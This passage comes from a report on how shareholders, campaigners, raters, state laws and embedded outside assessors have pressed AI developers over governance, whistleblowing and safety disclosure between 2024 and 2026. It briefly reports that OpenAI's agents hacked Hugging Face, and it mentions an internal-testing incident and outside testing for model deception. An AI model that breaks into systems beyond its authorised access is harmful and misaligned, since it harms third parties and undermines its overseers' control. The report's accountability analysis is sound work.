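Clear cases of a shareholder vote leading to change at the AI developers are hard to find. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the shareholder vote on misinformation, but it had already promised the report in July 2023.

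In 2025, Alphabet settled a derivative action, a lawsuit that pension funds had brought on the company's behalf over its antitrust problems. It agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a board committee for risk and compliance. The board created the Risk and Compliance Committee that October and later cited it as a reason to oppose the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee as the one case in which a proposal may have influenced the company, but the settlement explains the committee better because it bound the board, which an advisory vote does not.

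### SpaceX: a listing that closes most of the routes

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Its public shares have one vote each, but Elon Musk holds 85.1 percent of the votes, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). His extra votes never expire, and nobody can remove him as chief executive without his consent.

SpaceX also restricted shareholder lawsuits. Shareholders must take claims under federal securities law to arbitration and can't bring class actions. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a company require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its stock before they bring a derivative action. Three percent of SpaceX was worth more than $53 billion at the offer price. Pension funds could not have brought a case like the one against Alphabet under that threshold. Arbitration is usually private, so a dispute at SpaceX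 is unlikely to make internal records public as the Musk trial did at OpenAI.

Filing a shareholder proposal at SpaceX is also difficult. The newsletter Amuse on X, which admires these terms, describes the Texas requirement in *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*. A filer must hold $1 million of stock, or 3 percent of the company, for six months and ask holders of at least 67 percent of the votes for support. Musk holds 85.1 percent, so every filer has to ask him. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Three Layer Cake*, SpaceX says in its filing that it expects someone to challenge the Texas law eventually. If the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8, such a challenge would lose its most obvious argument, that federal rules let much smaller shareholders file.

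Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters that the structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

In May 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the head of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, who together oversaw more than $1 trillion, wrote to SpaceX. Their *Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) asked for either one vote per share or an end to some shares' extra votes within seven years. It also asked for a majority of independent directors and no mandatory arbitration. SpaceX listed a month later with mandatory arbitration and no end date for the extra votes.

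In their letter, they also explain why they had so little influence. Public pension funds put much of their money in index funds, which buy whatever companies are in the index. Once SpaceX joined the main indexes, the pension funds would own it whether they liked its governance or not, so they could not credibly threaten to avoid the stock.

The officials also wanted independent directors and a majority of outside shareholders to approve large deals with Musk's other companies. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported that SpaceX formed a special board committee in October to consider a merger with Tesla. Companies often do this when a controlling owner is on both sides of a deal, so the letter probably wasn't the reason. The committee also meets only half of the officials' request, because it doesn't give outside shareholders a vote.

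### Anthropic: more disclosure than power

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. The $81.3 billion share sale was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The founders' special share can outvote the public's shares, but Lichtenberg describes two situations in which that could change. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Neither is likely soon. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, so they control more than the 50.1 percent of votes that the special share carries.

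Even then, public shareholders would not choose the board majority, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups have large stakes in the company, so it is doubtful that they would support the trust if it put safety ahead of revenue.

Shareholders do get information. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic used to report on itself in blog posts and research papers on its own schedule, but must now publish results every quarter. Its prospectus also presented the founders' commitments to investors, including a promise to keep the option of moving more slowly for safety. Basic facts about Anthropic's ownership and control are now public, while EyesOnOpenAI spent two years asking OpenAI for the same kind of information. But Anthropic tells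 investors plainly in the prospectus that their votes generally won't affect the outcome.

A lawsuit may be more useful than a shareholder proposal. Shareholders need $2 million of stock to sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation, which is about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offer price. A proposal requires only $25,000 of stock, or about 300 shares, but the filer must have held them for a year. People who bought at the listing can't qualify before November 2027, so the first annual meeting they could realistically file for is in 2028, if Rule 14a-8 still exists then.

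## Published policies, ratings and disclosure laws, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders could press OpenAI through charity law and Alphabet through its shares, but neither route works at every developer. Since 2024 other groups have asked all the large developers for the same kinds of information, such as their rules for whistleblowers and the results of their safety tests. Disclosure was voluntary at first, but by the end of 2026 three states had passed laws requiring some of it.

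### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which became public in May 2024, were effective because staff pay included equity. The Information reported that departing employees had to sign or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that his equity was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the news broke, and Altman apologised.

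On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 withheld their names. The signatories argued that, with so little government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers these employees worried about didn't involve breaking the law.

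They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An anonymous channel was a much smaller request and would have made leaks less likely.

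In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before they went to a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent this, and published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, began a campaign on July 30, 2025, calling on six developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. WIN, an international network of whistleblowing groups, supported it from the start (WIN, 2025). More than 35 people and organisations signed. According to AIWI (2025), they included Kokotajlo, Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International, the Future of Life Institute, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was also fighting OpenAI's restructuring.

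AIWI's *AI Companies* sorts developers by how much they publish. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, including who may use it, who receives the reports and what protection the company promises. At Level 2 it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received and how many of the people who made them later left the company.

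AIWI asked every company to reach at least Level 1. This would do them little harm, since a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets and companies such as ASML and Heineken already publish theirs.

| Company | Response by December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Had published its policy in October 2024, before the campaign |
| Anthropic | Published the part that covers breaches of its own safety policy |
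| Google DeepMind | No full policy; Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions |
| Meta | No full policy; did not answer Transformer's questions |
| xAI | No full policy |
| Mistral | No full policy |

One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not tell Transformer which one, because he was still trying to work with it privately.

Reading the two published policies shows that neither arrangement for handling reports is very independent. OpenAI sent reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint became a lawsuit. Anthropic sent them to its Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large stake in the company. Complaints about him went to Anthropic's president, another co-founder. Anthropic's policy does, however, allow anonymous reports through an outside service.

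AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised Anthropic for acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, because Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, and a California law requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel took effect on January 1, 2026. But the law did not require Anthropic to publish its policy, so the campaign may deserve some credit for the publication. OpenAI updated its own policy in 2026, and The Information described the update as outdoing Anthropic.

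AIWI also cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that about 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their companies, while 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two groups aren't identical, but if they were, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. Some of that gap may exist because a company can't easily punish someone it hasn't identified. Employees still have good reason to study the policy before using it, but one who answered AIWI's survey said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. If the policy is public, staff can read it without asking.

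### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, publishes a report card on AI developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability (four indicators), and information sharing (ten indicators).

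The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They sent each company a questionnaire about matters it might not have published, such as whistleblower protections and outside testing. The experts gave each company a letter grade in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

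| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) identified the four companies that did not respond, which are also the bottom four. The institute's published method sets no penalty for not responding. The experts grade on what is public, so a company gets no credit for good safeguards it does not disclose.

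Failure to answer the questionnaire probably explains only part of the gap, since a company with little to report has less reason to answer. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, yet their scores differ by only 0.01. A company that has published almost nothing can't improve its grade much by answering a few questions.

Small differences in the index mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its average was 0.02 below the cutoff. If all seven experts graded all six areas and each grade counted equally, raising three of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+.

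The experts aren't neutral about AI policy either. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, one of OpenAI's most active critics. But OpenAI came second overall and first in risk assessment, so any bias against it can't have been very large.

In its index, the Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety advisory group, and asks Google DeepMind to clarify who can stop a release without the executives' agreement. The institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a problem that a review of published documents alone would have missed.

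It is doubtful that public ratings make companies more open. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed five companies' participation in the previous index's questionnaire, and five answered again in 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the developers of the main AI models became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before. The Future of Life Institute's experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers.

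### The protest at Google DeepMind

A campaign over one broken promise can be easier for the public to follow than a set of 37 indicators. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, took part in assessing those risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report. Google published a short one about three weeks later.

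On June 30, 2025, about 60 people from the campaign group PauseAI held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians from several parties had signed an open letter organised by PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google said it had kept its commitments and defended the delay by saying the March release was experimental.

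The critics had the better argument, because people were already using the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. But the Seoul promise set no deadline and allowed companies to withhold some sensitive information, so Google could argue that a late, thin report was enough.

Google published a safety report alongside Gemini 3 in November 2025. PauseAI's protest may have contributed, but California had already passed a law requiring such reports from January 2026. PauseAI's clearest success was getting legislators to read Google's voluntary commitment closely and complain that the company had broken it.

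### What three states put into law

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, made several of these requests compulsory. The law defines a large developer as one that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

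SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Google would have risked a fine as well as a protest if it had promised a report in its framework and then failed to produce one. The Midas Project relied on this provision in 2026 when it accused OpenAI of a violation.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions address the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, as LawAI pointed out before the bill passed. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who happens to find a flaw in a testing environment may not qualify. Transformer noted that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered more workers and set a lower threshold for what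 they could disclose.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law covers, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

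Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

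Several of OpenAI's critics campaigned for these laws. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California affiliate were among the sponsors of SB 53, and Encode also worked on the New York bill. Unlike AB 501, which would have banned conversions such as OpenAI's, SB 53 did not regulate the ownership or control of AI developers, which probably made it easier to pass. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups opposed it. In New York, the industry-funded committee Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the bill's author, its first electoral target.

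Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, wrote that OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Transformer reported that no AI company had openly done so. Both accounts are roughly right, because OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European rules, which would have weakened the bill without defeating it.

In August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend the state's AI safety law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request included independent audits, which would have added less to OpenAI's burden than it seemed because Illinois had passed its own audit requirement a month earlier.

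The main weakness of SB 53 for outsiders is that its incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027, so coalitions won't be able to tell which developers were responsible for incidents. The published frameworks are more useful, although companies may redact them to protect trade secrets and security.

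### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

OpenAI treated Common Sense Media, a large nonprofit that advises parents about media and technology, very differently from the groups it subpoenaed. Common Sense Media had co-sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to restrict chatbots for children. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media called it "genuinely sad" that the big technology companies had fought the bill.

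Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. Each included a provision that the measure with more votes would prevail. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI systems for children.

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their two California ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text, which would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control and stop showing children targeted advertising. Companies would also have to get independent audits of the risks to minors and report the results to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

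Common Sense Media bargained with OpenAI and could put a stricter measure before voters, which gave OpenAI a reason to make concessions. The groups that advised OpenAI on philanthropy in 2025 had no comparable leverage.

Other groups thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. More than two dozen organisations, including Encode and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure and leave the subject to legislators. According to Decrypt, they objected that the measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and made it harder for families to bring claims.

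There was good reason to prefer legislation to the ballot measure, because later changes to a voter-approved measure would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. An advocate told LAist that "we can't just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appear. OpenAI would have gained stable rules that it had helped write, in a field where products change every few months.

OpenAI later negotiated over a California chatbot law instead. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a new approach to state regulation. The law is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT, and it could become a model for other states.

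### Embedded assessors see more but can publish less

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies as assessors. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the material to independent experts and let them publish their conclusions. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

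This was a clear improvement on earlier practice. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

METR's first results from Anthropic came out on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Few companies would choose to publicise that disagreement, so METR clearly had some freedom.

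Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that it had reached a conclusion and roughly describe what was missing, but other experts could not check its work.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

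| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Coalitions such as Not For Private Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Internal tools and extensive unpublished data | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | Public documents, leaks and court records |
| What the company can keep out of print | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Nothing |
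| Subject | Mainly how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Control, money and compliance |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because OpenAI's worst known incident happened during internal testing. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. That may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, since the committee has no known staff of its own and will now get at least one technical report that OpenAI has not edited.

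Critics focused on the assessors' contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo Research, another of the assessors, may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

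OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that it expects to deepen the programmes, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This request process is better than a ban, but it doesn't help a frightened employee. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for an anonymous way to reach an independent organisation. OpenAI now has independent organisations in its offices, but most staff can't approach them in confidence.

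In terms of Arnstein's ladder, assessors get far more information than OpenAI's advisory commission did but no more power over the company's decisions.

### The broad coalitions of 2026

The alliances of 2026 were much wider than those that had fought OpenAI's restructuring. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. They also include Public Citizen, the Economic Security Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which are among OpenAI's longest-standing critics.

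A separate alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The Future of Life Institute and the Omidyar Network sit on its steering committee, and AIWI is a member. The coalition has five programmes: policy, alternative AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, public messaging, and markets for better AI. None of them is about who controls a developer or what its directors owe the public.

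The breadth of these alliances probably explains this. A teachers' union and a church group can easily agree that humans should stay in charge but may have no shared view on whether a trust or a charity should appoint a company's directors. Governance campaigns also need lawyers to read certificates of incorporation for months, and a coalition with five large programmes may prefer to spend its money on other work.

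In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Outsiders can't check whether developers follow the framework unless they can read it.

On November 12, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups went beyond requests and sued five of the leading AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A court is unlikely to order that, and the groups may have trouble showing standing. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to dismiss it, the groups could demand internal records from all five developers, which no group has obtained through an open letter or rating.
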